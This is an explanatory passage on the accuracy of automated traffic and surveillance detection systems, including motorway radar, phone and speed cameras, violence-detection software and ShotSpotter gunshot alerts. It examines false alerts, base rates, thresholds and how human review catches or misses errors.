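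If each detected vehicle produced one alert, a 5 per cent false rate would mean about 40 false alerts over the same period, compared with 140 missed vehicles. An operator has to check each false alert on a screen. If the operator mistakenly closes an empty lane, drivers are delayed by a few minutes. A missed vehicle may sit in a live lane until another driver phones, an operator happens to notice it or another vehicle hits it.

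Given how much worse a missed vehicle is than a false alert, it is odd that the system beats its target for false alerts by a wide margin and its target for detection by a narrow one. National Highways could perhaps make the radar system more sensitive. If the false rate rose to 14 per cent, still within the target, operators would see around 90 more false alerts a day across all 25 schemes. That looks worthwhile for even a modest number of extra detections. But it would work only if the radar is picking up the missed vehicles faintly and the software is discarding them. It would not help if the radar is broken or blocked by a tree. Too many false alerts would also lead operators to take real ones less seriously.

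The system used to be much worse. Huseyin (2022) reported in *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds* that detection rates ranged from 59.6 to 79.6 per cent across National Highways' five regions with smart motorways, all below the 80 per cent target. In some areas detection took more than a minute. The chair of Parliament's Transport Committee called the figures "chilling" in Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'*.

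By June 2023 National Highways had changed the software, partly to filter out multiple alerts from vehicles standing in ordinary queues. Highways Magazine reported that the system detected 89 per cent of stopped vehicles in tests that year. The figure was 86 per cent in 2024, when roadworks limited testing to 12 schemes. The results of 89, 86 and 85 per cent are not reliable evidence of a decline, because the three tests covered different sets of roads.

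National averages can also hide poor detection on individual stretches of road. In 2025, six of the 25 schemes missed the detection target. One of them, on the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, had missed it three years running, and in 2025 it detected 76 per cent of a sample of just 29 stopped vehicles. A scheme that truly detects 85 per cent would score that badly about one time in eight by chance, so the 2025 result is weak evidence by itself, but three failures in a row are harder to explain by chance. National Highways told the regulator that different equipment faults had affected the first two tests and that it had since fixed them, but a driver stopped in the outside lane faces the same danger whichever fault prevents detection.

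To save time, the system could respond to an alert by immediately lowering the speed limit and warning of a possible obstruction, leaving the operator to confirm the vehicle and close the lane. At the 2025 error rate, about one warning in twenty would be false. Closing the lane is the better step to leave to a person, since mistakes are more harmful there and delay matters less. Drivers who keep finding closed lanes empty learn to ignore the red X, which protects people only if drivers obey it.

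### From a photograph to a fine

Enforcement needs more checking than this, and unusually full figures on that checking are available for a camera scheme in the Australian state of Queensland. The cameras photograph drivers to detect those holding phones or not wearing seatbelts properly. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the state has used the system, with cameras from Acusensus, since July 2021.

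The camera photographs a passing car, and image-recognition software checks the picture for a possible phone or seatbelt offence. If the software finds none, the case normally ends there. If it flags one, another program crops the picture to hide irrelevant details, and an employee of the camera company looks at what remains. If the employee also sees a possible offence, the picture goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review it and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can then contest the fine in court.

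The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports how many cases were left after each stage in 2024. The percentages are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Stage | Cases | Share that went on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the picture | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Company employee reviews it | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Revenue Office reviews it | 137,000 | 83% |
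| Revenue Office issues a fine | 114,000 | |

The first figure counts assessments, not cars, because the software can assess the same picture once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The software still spared people about 206 million assessments, more than any police force could have done by hand.

The software cuts the human workload by almost 99 per cent, but the second row shows that company employees rejected about 95 per cent of what it flagged. The large reduction in workload therefore does not mean that the software's flags are usually right. If the state had removed the reviewers and changed nothing else, it would have sent out 2.7 million fines instead of 114,000.

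The Audit Office explains that the high number of reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves, so it isn't necessarily a defect. Flagging too many cases costs the company some wages, but the reviewers can reject the surplus. Without reviewers, a sensible operator would raise the software's threshold, issuing fewer wrong fines than with the current settings but missing more offenders. Still, the figures show that people in this scheme do more than approve what the software finds.

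The Revenue Office then rejected about one in six of the cases that the company's employees had passed. Steve Silva, the officer who checked Modesto's red-light photographs, rejected about one in five, though no person had screened them before him. It is reassuring that the final reviewers still reject this many cases, but we don't know how many they should have rejected, because every reviewer in the chain works from the same picture. The 114,000 also includes fines that the Revenue Office later withdrew, so it is not a count of proven offences.

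The state's transport department audits the results every week to check that the software agrees with human assessments. The Audit Office accepted that the department had some sensible controls, but criticised it for never fully assessing the system's ethical risks or whether its controls were complete and effective. The department had introduced the cameras before the state government required such an assessment.

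The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *Камери зі ШІ виявили тисячі порушників на дорогах* describes a two-week trial of Acusensus cameras at two sites in the West Midlands of England. The cameras recorded about 17,200 probable seatbelt offences and 1,900 probable phone offences. Operators checked a sample of 8,024 images, and nobody was fined because it was a trial. UNIAN's opening sentence calls the total "violations", but if the software flagged drivers as freely as Queensland's, most of the cases may not have been offences. The two systems may have had different settings, so Queensland's rejection rate may not apply. Without the result of the sample check, though, the trial does not establish how many drivers broke the law.

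### When the camera has the wrong speed limit

A photograph can establish whether a driver was holding a phone, but it is much less useful when the mistake lies outside the picture. This happened in England between at least 2021 and 2025, when cameras of a type known as HADECS3X enforced variable speed limits on some motorways and A-roads. The cameras were meant to compare a car's speed with the limit on the electronic signs, but the signs were a separate system and the cameras did not always have the limit that drivers could see.

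Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* says the cameras took about 17.33 seconds to register a new limit. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* describes the same interval as a programmed delay. In a simplified example, the signs change from 40 to 60 miles per hour, and ten seconds later a driver passes at 57. She is driving legally, but the camera is still using the old limit and records her as speeding. If the limit instead dropped from 60 to 40, the delay would work in her favour, because a camera still using 60 would not record her at 57.

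Some delay is necessary, because drivers need time to slow down when a limit drops. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* links the fault to a 10-second grace period that was supposed to stop cameras from activating just after a limit rose or fell. According to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026), the independent reviewer Tracy Westall found that rapid changes of limit caused the wrong activations. That would explain why the fault was rare and why ordinary use did not expose it.

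Lightwood, the roads minister at the time, told Parliament in a written statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that there had been about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras, or about one in 2,300. Not every activation leads to a penalty, so fewer than 2,650 people were wrongly punished.

By most standards this system was very accurate, which helped to conceal the fault. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) calculates that there were fewer than two wrong activations a day across 154 cameras. Westall found that the errors were spread over 22 police areas. An officer in any one area would have seen one perhaps every couple of weeks, among thousands of correct records that looked the same.

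A member of the public found it. A driver on the M5 had dashcam footage that showed a mismatch between the signs and the camera, after the police had wrongly sent out a notice of intended prosecution. Westall writes that the fault could have stayed undetected without that footage. What happened next was slow:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | National Highways begins upgrading the cameras |
| 25 January 2025 | Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerts National Highways to a possible problem |
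| 10 September 2025 | National Highways informs the Department for Transport |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the problem is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways has the supplier stop sending variable-limit data to the police |
| 16 December 2025 | The government tells Parliament |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes Westall's review and announces that the cameras have lost their official approval |

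Nearly nine months passed between the police's warning and the day the data stopped. At the average rate, the cameras would have produced about 400 more wrong activations in that time. Westall identified ten missed opportunities to respond sooner, which Auto Express attributes to a lack of accessible data or clear leadership.

The fault also proved hard to repair, although in principle a shared software fault is easy to correct, since one change fixes every machine and the stored records identify everyone affected. National Highways developed what Highways Magazine calls a "data check" to prevent further wrong prosecutions, and by December 2025 the Home Office had approved a solution. Ten months later it was still not in place, as Ames (2026) pointed out in *Speed camera go-slow continues* after the new roads minister, Justin Madders, answered a question in Parliament. Joint testing then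 found a possible second fault, and the Home Office concluded that nobody could resolve the problems in a reasonable time.

The Home Office revoked the HADECS3X cameras' type approval, the status that lets courts accept a device's data more easily as evidence. National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, and has put extra patrols on the affected roads. It also uses its existing roadside cameras to help monitor whether drivers comply, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026).

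### Putting the fines right

Drivers who had paid wrongly were due a refund and the removal of any penalty points. The transport minister, Lord Hendy, told the House of Lords that the police were contacting each person affected (Hansard, 2026). The government says it has offered redress to everyone it could identify and contact. This leaves out anyone it could not find, including any drivers caught between 2019, when the upgrade began, and 2021, when the published count starts. A refund also does little for drivers who lost their jobs as well as their licences.

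The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Lightwood told Parliament that this meant cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of a penalty, and dropping thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. The fault occurred in fewer than one activation in a thousand, so most of those drivers had presumably been speeding. The cancellations therefore let off far more guilty drivers than the number of innocent drivers caught by the fault.

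The police are hard to blame for this, because they had no quick way to tell a good record from a bad one, and no one should be prosecuted on evidence that the prosecutor has reason to doubt. If National Highways had given them a searchable record of what each sign displayed at each second, the police could have dropped only the bad cases.

Madders justified the final decision by saying that even "a hypothetical risk" of incorrect prosecutions was unacceptable. If taken literally, that standard would rule out every speed camera and every police officer with a radar gun. National Highways' modelling put the probability of the circumstances behind the second fault at no more than 0.1 per cent, and there was no evidence that the fault had affected a real case. On those numbers alone, scrapping the cameras looks excessive.

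The better argument for revocation is that the numbers came from the organisation that had missed the first fault for years. Under type approval, a court accepts a camera's accuracy largely on trust, because a driver cannot inspect the camera. An error rate of one in a thousand might be tolerable if an independent check caught the errors, but here catching them had depended on drivers who happened to own a dashcam.

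It did not help that ministers repeatedly said the fault affected cameras on 0.2 per cent of England's roads. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, objects that all motorways and major A-roads together make up only about 2.4 per cent of those roads. The 154 cameras covered 440 miles, or about a tenth of the motorway and major A-road network. Village lanes without cameras should not be counted in either calculation, because nobody risked a wrong fine there.

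### What a second look can catch

The English fault lay mainly in data linkage, the connection between one system's records and another's. Sensing worked well enough, but a camera could record the car and its speed correctly and still flag an innocent driver because the limit it used was out of date. The grace period also involved a coded rule, since somebody had to decide how long drivers should have to react. The type of fault affects the choice of safeguard, because checking the photograph corrects only some kinds of error.

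| Where the fault lies | Example | Whether the photograph reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing or classifying | Software labels a wallet as a phone | Usually, if the picture is clear |
| Data linkage | A camera uses a limit that the sign no longer displays | Only if the picture also shows the sign |
| Coded rule | Software counts one spell of speeding as several offences | No, because every photograph is genuine |

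Queensland's reviewers are well placed to catch the first kind of error. Having two more people check the same pictures would catch a few more misidentified wallets but no linkage errors. Catching those requires comparing the camera's record with a separate log of the sign. A computer can do this consistently for all 6 million activations, so it is a poor use of a person's time. A person would instead investigate the mismatches, with the authority to stop the fines while doing so.

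The third kind requires somebody to check the program against the law before it goes into use, as the experiment with 52 student programmers suggested. Once the program is in use, recalculating a sample of finished cases by hand would help. Each check has to cover the whole case, from the speed reading to the penalty on the notice, because a clerk who sees only the photograph has no reason to question the number of points.

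Complaints are also evidence, but authorities tend to treat them one at a time. The M5 driver's challenge was evidence about a type of camera as well as about one journey. When an appeal succeeds because a machine was wrong, it would be sensible for the authority to search for other cases with the same cause before it closes the file. It should also set a deadline for suspending the fines if it cannot rule out a general fault. National Highways eventually found the other wrong activations in England through such a search.

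### What switching off a camera costs

Whether it was right to disable the English cameras depends partly on how many injuries they had been preventing. This is hard to measure because authorities often put cameras where there have recently been crashes. Suppose a stretch of road averages four injury crashes a year but has eight in a bad one. The council installs a camera, and the next year there are four again. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the camera appears to have halved the crashes, but the number would probably have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A fair study needs several years of earlier data and similar roads without cameras for comparison.

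Some governments have not kept the records that such a study would require. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Auditor-General could not determine whether phone and seatbelt cameras had improved road safety. Smy's *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* reports that the auditors also found inaccurate data and a lack of evidence for how the state had chosen the cameras' locations. The article opens by saying there are "no signs" the programme has saved lives. That is fair, but records this poor would not show whether it had.

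The number of deaths linked to an offence is a rough ceiling on how many enforcement could prevent. UNIAN reports 32 deaths linked to phone use at the wheel and 133 linked to unworn seatbelts in Britain in 2025, so the ceiling for seatbelt cameras is about four times that for phone cameras. Even cameras on every road would prevent fewer deaths than these, since some crashes kill people who are wearing a belt.

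England has accidentally created the conditions for a useful study of speed cameras. From 17 October 2025 the affected cameras sent no variable-limit data to the police, but the government did not announce this until 16 December. Lightwood explained that ministers had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement and change how people drove. For those two months, drivers were slowing down for cameras that could not get them fined for breaking a variable limit, and after that they had reason to suspect it. If speeds stayed the same in the first period and rose in the second, that would be decent evidence that the cameras had worked as a deterrent. The extra patrols and the normal difference between autumn and winter traffic would complicate the comparison.

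A change in injuries would take much longer to detect. Motorways and major A-roads had 1,931 deaths and serious injuries in 2024. If the affected tenth of the network had an average share, that would be about 190 a year, and a 10 per cent rise would mean 19 more people killed or seriously injured. A single year's figure can vary by that much through chance. Speeds are quicker to study because motorway sensors already measure the traffic. In 2025, National Highways began combining those measurements with its records of signs and signals to find out how many drivers comply with the limits.

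## Detecting violence by machine: why most alerts can be false

A roadside camera can measure a car's speed, but there is no sensor for aggression. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, made this point to a committee of Berlin's parliament in June 2026, according to the transcript, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026). Software has to infer a fight from the way bodies move, or a gun from a small shape in somebody's hand, and it is sometimes wrong. Almost everything a street camera records is harmless, so even a tiny error rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

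### From pixels to an alert

Gun detectors mostly rely on object detection. Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures of guns. The network then marks the parts of a new picture that resemble guns and gives each a confidence score. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists several difficulties: guns take up little of the frame, the video is often poor, the light varies, and other objects look similar. At a distance, a pistol may cover only a few dozen pixels, and a phone in an outstretched hand can have much the same outline. Some systems also use posture, as in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025). This should help with a phone held at someone's side, but less with one held out in both hands to take a photograph.

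A fight is hard to recognise in a single picture, because a raised arm may be the start of a punch or a wave. The software therefore analyses a sequence of frames. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes a typical design, which takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a short clip. One network extracts the visual features of each frame, and another combines them to estimate the probability that the clip shows violence.

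The Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation, has built a system that first reduces everyone in view to a stick figure. Markus Müller, who works on it, told the Berlin committee that his team trains it to recognise only hitting, kicking and strangling. A stick figure has no skin colour or sex, which is good for privacy, but it also has no facial expression. Two stick figures hugging look rather like one strangling the other, and children play-fighting make many of the same movements as children who are really fighting.

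Both kinds of software produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a threshold, such as a probability of 0.8, above which the system sends an alert. The designer can also require several successive clips to exceed the threshold, which filters out momentary mistakes but delays the alert and may miss a single quick blow.

### A million clips and ten assaults

The numbers in this example are invented. A city's cameras produce 1,000,000 clips a day, about as many as 58 cameras recording five-second clips around the clock. Ten of the clips show assaults. The software detects 90 per cent of the assaults and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless clips.

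The software therefore sends 9 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,990 clips, which are harmless, producing about 1,000 false alerts. Only about 9 alerts in 1,009, or 0.9 per cent, are true, even though the software is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless clips.

The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value. It depends on both the software and the base rate, which here is one assault per 100,000 clips. If half the clips showed assaults, the same software with the same settings would be right in 99.9 per cent of its alerts.

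For half the alerts in the original example to be true, the software could send only 9 false ones a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.0009 per cent. That is less than a hundredth of the example's rate. Detecting more assaults would barely help, because even catching all ten would raise the share of true alerts only from 0.9 to 1 per cent.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also loses some real assaults. The table continues the invented example:

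| Threshold | Assaults detected, out of 10 | Harmless clips flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 0.01% | 100 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.001% | 10 | 29% |

Operators see every false alert but don't usually find out what the software missed, so they have a reason to set the threshold too high. Something like this happened at the 2024 Paris Olympics, after France had passed a law allowing a trial of software that analysed live security video at large events. The official assessment, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), reports that the RATP, which runs the Paris metro, had the software alert staff to sudden crowd movements only if the crowd was moving very fast. The RATP got no such alerts during the Games, and the committee concluded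 that there was too little evidence to judge the software.

The share of alerts that are false is also easy to confuse with the share of harmless scenes that the software flags. Marx told the Berlin hearing that, according to press reports, the city wanted no more than 25 per cent of alerts to be false. That target is stricter than it may sound. He assumed 100,000 scenes a day on one square, with perhaps 100 real incidents among them. If the software detected 90 of those, it could send only 30 false alerts, which is about 0.03 per cent of harmless scenes. Marx said that current research on real footage was nowhere near what was needed. His figure of 100 incidents a day is also high for one square. With one a day, the limit would be about 0.0003 per cent.

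### What a benchmark score leaves out

Published scores look much better than this. On RWF-2000, a standard set of test clips, *Vi-SAFE* (2025) reports 88 per cent accuracy and *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) reports 95.25 per cent. *Exploring Personalized Federated Learning Architectures for Violence Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2025) explains that RWF-2000 contains 1,000 violent and 1,000 non-violent five-second clips of real security-camera footage, so the base rate is one in two. If a system with 95 per cent accuracy is equally accurate on violent and harmless clips, it flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. In the invented city, that would be about 50,000 false alerts a day.

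*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tests its software on 150 clips from a separate collection of surveillance video. The software raised the correct alarm for 82 per cent of the fights and 78 per cent of the vandalism, and flagged none of the 50 normal clips. The paper's conclusion that "the alert is almost always correct" is fair for this test, in which two thirds of the clips show a crime, but it would not hold on a street, where crime is much rarer.

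Fifty normal clips without a false alarm is also weak evidence. Software that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal clips would pass that test about one time in thirteen. The researchers would have needed about 330,000 normal clips without a false alarm to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the false-positive rate was below 0.0009 per cent.

Demonstrations of such software are even less informative. Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat, told the Berlin hearing about one he had seen in Stuttgart, in which a man ran through a crowd with a large machete. The software directed officers to him, and they disarmed him within 60 seconds. Marx replied that the scene was staged, with clear actions and none of the rain, shadows or people blocking the view that would affect a camera in Berlin.

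### Mannheim and Hamburg

Mannheim police have been testing Fraunhofer's stick-figure system since December 2018. Müller told AlgorithmWatch for *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police* that officers would at first switch the feature off because it flagged so many movements. Later it was flagging hugs as strangling. Müller said this wasn't necessarily a problem, since a stranger might hug someone against their will, and a police officer should take a look. That is a reasonable argument for having an officer check the screen, but by that standard hardly any alert about a hug would count as an error.

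Mannheim cannot say what share of its alerts were true. The state's interior ministry explained in *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2023) that the police used the alerts only to develop the software and did not log them in a standard way. The ministry also called the system's results very reliable and robust, which is hard to assess without standard records.

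People monitoring Mannheim's screens in the ordinary way spotted 686 incidents relevant to the police in 2022 and 552 in the first ten months of 2023. Officers intervened immediately in 334 of the 2023 cases, 185 of which involved a suspected crime. To be of benefit, the software would have to improve on these results or allow fewer people to do the same work.

By February 2025 the police had connected 40 cameras to the software, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). They were also trying a "black monitor" that stays dark until the software detects something, while staff continued to watch the normal screens. The ministry extended the five-year project by three years, to the end of 2026, and promised a scientific evaluation for early 2027.

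Hamburg tried the same software with four cameras for three months in 2023 on the Hansaplatz, a busy square near the main station. According to Euro Security, the police wanted it to detect behaviour such as hitting, kicking, pushing and the gathering of onlookers. Alerts went to the guard room of the local police station, where staff decided whether the situation was dangerous.

The police counted eleven relevant incidents. Marx put the total at 1,400 alerts, which would make about 0.8 per cent of them relevant. Philipp Knopp, a social scientist who studied the trial, reported more than 1,000 irrelevant alerts. He added that the Hamburg police, who collected the numbers, did not consider them very valid, so the share is best read as around one per cent. Officers told his team that embraces, children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground had set off false alerts.

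Hamburg's result is close to the one in the invented example, but for different reasons. If the cameras ran all day, 1,400 alerts in three months is about four per camera per day, compared with 17 in the example, so the software sent fewer false alerts. But even a square with a reputation for crime has very little violence in an average five seconds. The software found only one relevant incident for every 33 days of recording by a camera, while the example assumes a real assault about every six days.

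One of the eleven incidents was a serious assault in which one person apparently kicked another in the head. Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*, a report by the German news agency dpa, says the police learned of it only from the software, because nobody on the busy square had called them. Hamburg then changed its law and began a longer trial, planned to last until September 2026. In November 2025, the OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* listed a second square, the Hachmannplatz, among the sites.

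### London and the Paris Olympics

Transport for London tested 11 algorithms at Willesden Green Underground station between October 2022 and September 2023. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, which draws on reporting by Wired, says the software issued more than 44,000 alerts and sent 19,000 of them to station staff. The system looked for weapons and aggressive behaviour, but the Wired journalist Matt Burgess writes that most alerts were for fare dodging. Others concerned wheelchair users, prams and rough sleepers. The total therefore doesn't show how well the software detected violence.

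A police officer had posed in the closed station with a machete and a handgun to create training pictures. There was too little footage of aggression to train on, so the system flagged people with both arms raised. That posture might signal a threat, but people also raise their arms to surrender or to greet a friend. Even with fare dodging, which seems much easier to define, the software wrongly flagged children who were following their parents through the gates.

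The French trial did not cover fights, though some RATP staff asked for that. It covered eight kinds of event, including people entering forbidden areas, dense crowds, abandoned objects and guns. The alerts went to authorised operators in the control rooms of the Paris police, the RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes. These are the RATP's figures for the Olympics:

| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts worth passing on for possible action |
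|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |

Three-quarters of the 2,085 alerts were correct, a far higher share than in Hamburg, but operators found only 14 of the 2,085 (0.7 per cent) worth passing on. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false positives, where the software is mistaken, from operational ones, where it correctly reports something nobody needs to know. A maintenance worker on the tracks is a typical operational false positive. During the Games, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects. It classed 168 as wrong, and 81 of the 102 correct ones were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 of any interest.

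A better detector would do little to reduce alerts like these, because it would still flag the maintenance worker. The operator would have to enter who is allowed on the tracks, since a camera that doesn't identify people cannot determine this. The committee also thought there were few interventions partly because the police presence at the Games was so large that officers were often already on the scene. The Olympic results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at an ordinary station at night.

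The French Senate concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or dropping it. Deputies in the National Assembly have since considered how to run the experiment at the 2030 Winter Games.

### Guns that the software missed

Cannes was the only French operator to test gun detection. The Paris police, SNCF and the RATP used a different supplier, Wintics, which chose not to offer it because its software was not good enough at it. At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, the detector sent many false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It also missed some guns that police officers carried openly, particularly those held close to the body.

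The results were better at the Christmas market, after the city chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings. The software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, although it still confused bag straps and pushchairs with weapons. Across all the events in Cannes, only one alert led officers to check in person, and it was for a blunt katana won at a funfair stall.

Software can also miss a gun because it is out of the camera's view, as in the fatal shooting at Antioch High School, or because the software has not been trained to recognise the threat. Müller told the Berlin committee that his system would not react if somebody walked through a shopping street aiming a rifle, because his team had trained it only on hitting, kicking and strangling. He wants to add the posture of a person taking aim. He said two people would still be alive if such a system had been outside the synagogue in Halle,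 where a gunman attacked in 2019. The system might well have recognised the gunman's posture, but recognising it would not have been enough to stop him. The French committee noted that gun detection works only on visible weapons and helps only if the police can arrive very quickly.

Few of these trials measured how much the software missed. National Highways checks its radar by watching a full day of footage, but this works less well for assaults because they are rare. In the invented example, one clip in 100,000 shows an assault, so a reviewer would have to watch about 139 hours of video to find one. Staged tests are more practical, and the French committee had wanted operators to stage abandoned bags, fires and intrusions. These tests may make the software look too good if the actors make their movements obvious, but they at least show when a detector cannot recognise a holstered pistol.

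### When a one-per-cent alert is worth checking

Müller answered the complaint about false alerts by saying that his system makes no decisions. It opens a window on a screen and perhaps makes a sound, and a trained person either dismisses the alert or sends a patrol. He compared it to the emergency telephone line, which also receives tens of thousands of false reports.

This is a good argument if alerts take little effort to check. An alert is worth checking when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the value of catching the incident, exceeds the effort of checking. If that chance is one per cent, catching one incident has to be worth about 100 checks. If staff in Hamburg needed 30 seconds to dismiss an alert, 1,400 alerts took them about 12 hours over three months. They learned of eleven incidents, including a kick to the head that no one had reported. Most people would accept 12 hours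 of checking for that, so the system could be useful even though 99 per cent of its alerts were irrelevant.

The trade-off gets worse when staff receive more alerts than they can handle. At the Cannes film festival, the software sent 37,194 alarms of all kinds. If it ran continuously for the festival's twelve days, it sent an average of one every 28 seconds. The city had assigned one officer to each shift. Operators dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. They never got to the other 11,555, so detecting a real emergency among those would have made no difference.

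Someone must also be able to act in time. SNCF did not use the software in stations where no officer could respond quickly, because an alert about a person crossing the tracks is useless if help is several minutes away. The reviewer also needs enough evidence to decide. With a few seconds of video from before and after the alert, a reviewer can usually tell a hug from strangling, but a single frame may not be enough. Emergency line operators have an advantage here because they can ask the caller questions.

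A second software check could reduce the number of false alerts. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) proposes passing suspicious frames to a vision-language model, a program that can describe a picture in words. In the invented example, a check that rejected 95 per cent of the false alerts and kept every true one would leave 9 true and 50 false, so about 15 per cent of the remaining alerts would be true. This assumes that the model and the detector make different mistakes, which is optimistic when both work from the same picture.

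Above all, somebody must check the picture before anything happens to the people in it. If officers went to every alert in the invented city, they would make about 1,000 needless trips a day to reach nine assaults. Many of those trips would end with an officer questioning a couple who had been hugging, and if the alert was for a gun, the officers might arrive with their own weapons drawn, as happened at Kenwood High School. Gunshot-detection microphones provide no picture, so their alerts are harder to check from a desk.

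Even when officers check alerts from a desk, false alerts affect some people more than others. On the Hansaplatz, people lying on the ground set off alerts, and they were often homeless, with few other places to go. Someone who sleeps on the square could come to an officer's attention every night without having done anything wrong, while a commuter might be on screen for only a few seconds a day.

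A low threshold therefore makes sense for alerts that show an officer a picture, but not for alerts that dispatch an officer. Similarly, Berlin's police law allows software to analyse the video but forbids it to trigger official action automatically.

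## Sending police automatically: the record of gunshot alerts

Until September 2024, a loud bang on Chicago's South or West Side could bring armed police without anyone calling them. The city had covered about 100 square miles with ShotSpotter, a microphone system made by SoundThinking, and police rules required an immediate dispatch to every alert. Several people handled an alert before officers set off, but no city employee had to decide whether it justified sending them.

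More than 180 American cities use the system, according to a company figure in The Conversation (2026). Researchers have studied it long enough to compare the alerts' benefits for some people with their harms to others, which nobody can yet do for cameras meant to detect guns or fights.

### From a bang to a patrol car

ShotSpotter's sensors sit on street lights and buildings and record the moment a bang reaches each of them. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if sensor B picks up a bang half a second after sensor A, the gun was about 170 metres closer to A than to B. The places that fit that description form a curve on a map. A third sensor produces another curve, and the gun was where the curves cross. Extra sensors help to expose mistakes, such as those caused by echoes. If a building blocks the direct sound and a sensor picks up an echo 0.1 seconds later, the calculation adds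 about 34 metres to that sensor's distance, which may be enough to send officers to the wrong back yard.

*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) concerns this part of the process. Its authors, who work for the company and own a stake in it, thank Pittsburgh's police for a live-fire test of the system. Live-fire tests are a good way to measure location accuracy because the testers know where the gun was, but they cannot show how often the system misclassifies fireworks as gunfire in an ordinary week.

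Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire, and a company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to tell the police. In Chicago, according to the Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the alert then appeared in an app that dispatchers, police analysts and some patrol officers could see. An analyst reported it to the city's emergency communications office, which sent officers, giving the alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress. Officers with the app on their phones could also go without waiting for a dispatcher.

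Dispatch was automatic for practical purposes, although people handled each alert at several points. Only the company's reviewer had the job of judging whether anyone had fired a gun, and the reviewer had a short recording and no view of the street. The analyst and the dispatcher applied a rule that police commanders had already written.

### One dispatch in nine

The Inspector General's staff examined the alerts that led to a dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021:

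| | Number | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts with a recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that led to a dispatch | 50,176 | 100% | |
| Alerts with a recorded outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% | 100% |
| Evidence of a gun offence | 4,556 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Linked to at least one police stop | 1,056 | 2.1% | |

The two percentages for gun offences are easy to confuse. The office's summary gives 9.1 per cent just after the figure of 41,830, although 4,556 is 10.9 per cent of that number. The higher percentage is probably fairer, because many of the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome may be repeat alerts about the same gunfire. The dispatch system marked almost the same number of alerts, 8,379, as duplicates.

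About one dispatch in nine produced evidence of a gun offence, but the other eight alerts were not necessarily false. Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, points out that revolvers leave no shell casings and that people who were shot at but not hurt may not cooperate with the police. Someone who fires from a car may drive away with the casings inside. Officers who arrive several minutes later, in the dark, can miss a casing in the grass.

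Evidence of a gun offence doesn't prove that an alert was right either. In 239 of the 4,556 cases, the recorded offence was unlawful possession of a handgun, and someone carrying a handgun near the site of an alert may not have fired it. The Chicago figures therefore can't establish how accurate the system was. The company claimed 97 per cent accuracy for 2019 to 2021, but Topper and Ferrazares (2024) note in a draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* that nobody had tested this claim independently.

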